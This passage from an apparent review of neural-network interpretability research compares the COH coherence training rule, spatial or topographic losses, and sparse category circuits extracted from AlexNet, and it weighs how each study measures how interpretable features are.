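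In image networks, the closest evidence comes from Truong and Hasson, who did not set out to test interpretability. They found that units trained with the weight rule were inactive (had zero activity) for a smaller share of images than units in ordinary networks or units trained with the activity rule. They regard this as an advantage because such units are sensitive to more inputs. For interpretation it is more likely a drawback, since it is harder to tell what a unit represents when it responds to most images than when it responds to a few. However, how often a unit responds is only a rough guide to what it represents.

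### Coherent features without a sheet

In *Learning Coherent Representations*, Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026) define closeness by activity alone, without a sheet. They were inspired by head direction cells, neurons that respond when an animal faces a certain way. These cells are easy to interpret because each covers one continuous range of directions.

Their training rule, COH, asks every feature to respond to a group of similar inputs. For feature *j* it penalises

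V(j) = Σ v(i, j) · ‖r(i) − m(j)‖²,

where r(i) is the list of all the features' activities for input *i*, v(i, j) is the share of feature *j*'s squared activity that falls on that input, and m(j) is the average of the lists r(i), weighted by those shares. A feature that responds to "March", "April" and "June" has a low V if the network represents those words similarly. One that responds to "March", "river" and "seven" has a high V. The rule applies the same penalty with inputs and features exchanged, so each input should activate a group of similar features. Further terms make sure that some feature describes each input well and that some input needs each feature.

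Gaukstad and colleagues prove that if these quantities are small and the averaging doesn't stretch distances, then the inputs and the features have nearly the same overall shape. For example, if the inputs form a circle, the features do too.

They tested this with a network that compressed and rebuilt images of the digit 6 at 72 angles. They called a feature "tuned" if the arrows for its responses added up to a single arrow more than half as long as their combined length. This is the same calculation as for orientation selectivity, but without doubling the angles. In five runs, 100% of features were tuned with COH, 63% with a sparsity penalty and 44% with neither. The COH features were also less sparse, with about a third active for a typical image, compared with a fifth under the sparsity penalty. Having fewer active features therefore doesn't necessarily make them clearer, which is another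 reason for caution about the 11% drop in the vision transformers.

With two digits, 3 and 7, some networks kept the digits apart, while others merged them into one circle that recorded the angle but not the digit. Both solutions satisfy the rule. Adding a sparsity penalty reliably kept the digits apart.

The researchers also trained a small language model with 256 features for its 2,000 words. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the ten words that most activated each feature and asked whether all ten belonged to one category. In the model with COH, an average of 88 of the 256 features passed, including features for years, family members and hedging adverbs. None passed in a comparison model without COH that also had only positive activities.

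This effect is much larger than any in the vision transformers, but the two studies measure different things. Ranka and colleagues calculate selectivity from a unit's whole range of activity and count only ImageNet classes as concepts. Gaukstad and colleagues accept any category that a language model can recognise, but consider only the ten words that activate a feature most strongly. A feature that responds most strongly to the names of months could pass their test even if it also responded moderately to hundreds of unrelated words, which would give it a low selectivity score.

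COH is also trained to do something close to what the test measures. Because the network already represents related words similarly, a feature that responds to similar words will often match a category. The result is still informative because the categories are not part of the rule, but it meets only one of the two conditions for an interpretation. Gaukstad and colleagues show that many features correspond to concepts. They don't test whether changing a feature alters the model's predictions in the expected way, which patching addresses.

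It is unclear whether the method would work in an image classifier. Gaukstad and colleagues expect that training with labels would remove most of the variation within each class, leaving the rule little structure to preserve.

### Circuits from an ordinary AlexNet

Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, isolated a circuit for each of the 1,000 categories of an ordinary AlexNet trained without any spatial or topological rule. They estimated each weight's contribution to a category's output by multiplying activity by the gradient of that output. Then they set the least important weights to zero until the circuit could no longer replace the whole network with acceptable accuracy.

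In the test, each circuit calculated the score for its own category, while the full network supplied the other 999 scores. Average accuracy on new images was 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the intact network, so the circuits kept 90.9% of the performance with an average of 45.3% of their weights removed.

An average "sparse" circuit still contains more than half of the network's weights, far too many for a person to inspect. Most of the circuits overlapped heavily, though some were clearly separate. Two random circuits of average size would have about 38% of their combined weights in common, so only overlap above that level shows that two categories depend on the same connections.

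The method nevertheless finds a category's connections through every layer, whereas a cluster on a sheet shows only which units in one layer respond alike. It also selects weights by their estimated effect on the output, regardless of where the units lie. A spatial loss would have to improve on this to justify the drop in accuracy. Extracting circuits in the same way from an AlexNet trained with a spatial loss would show whether the circuits become smaller or overlap less.
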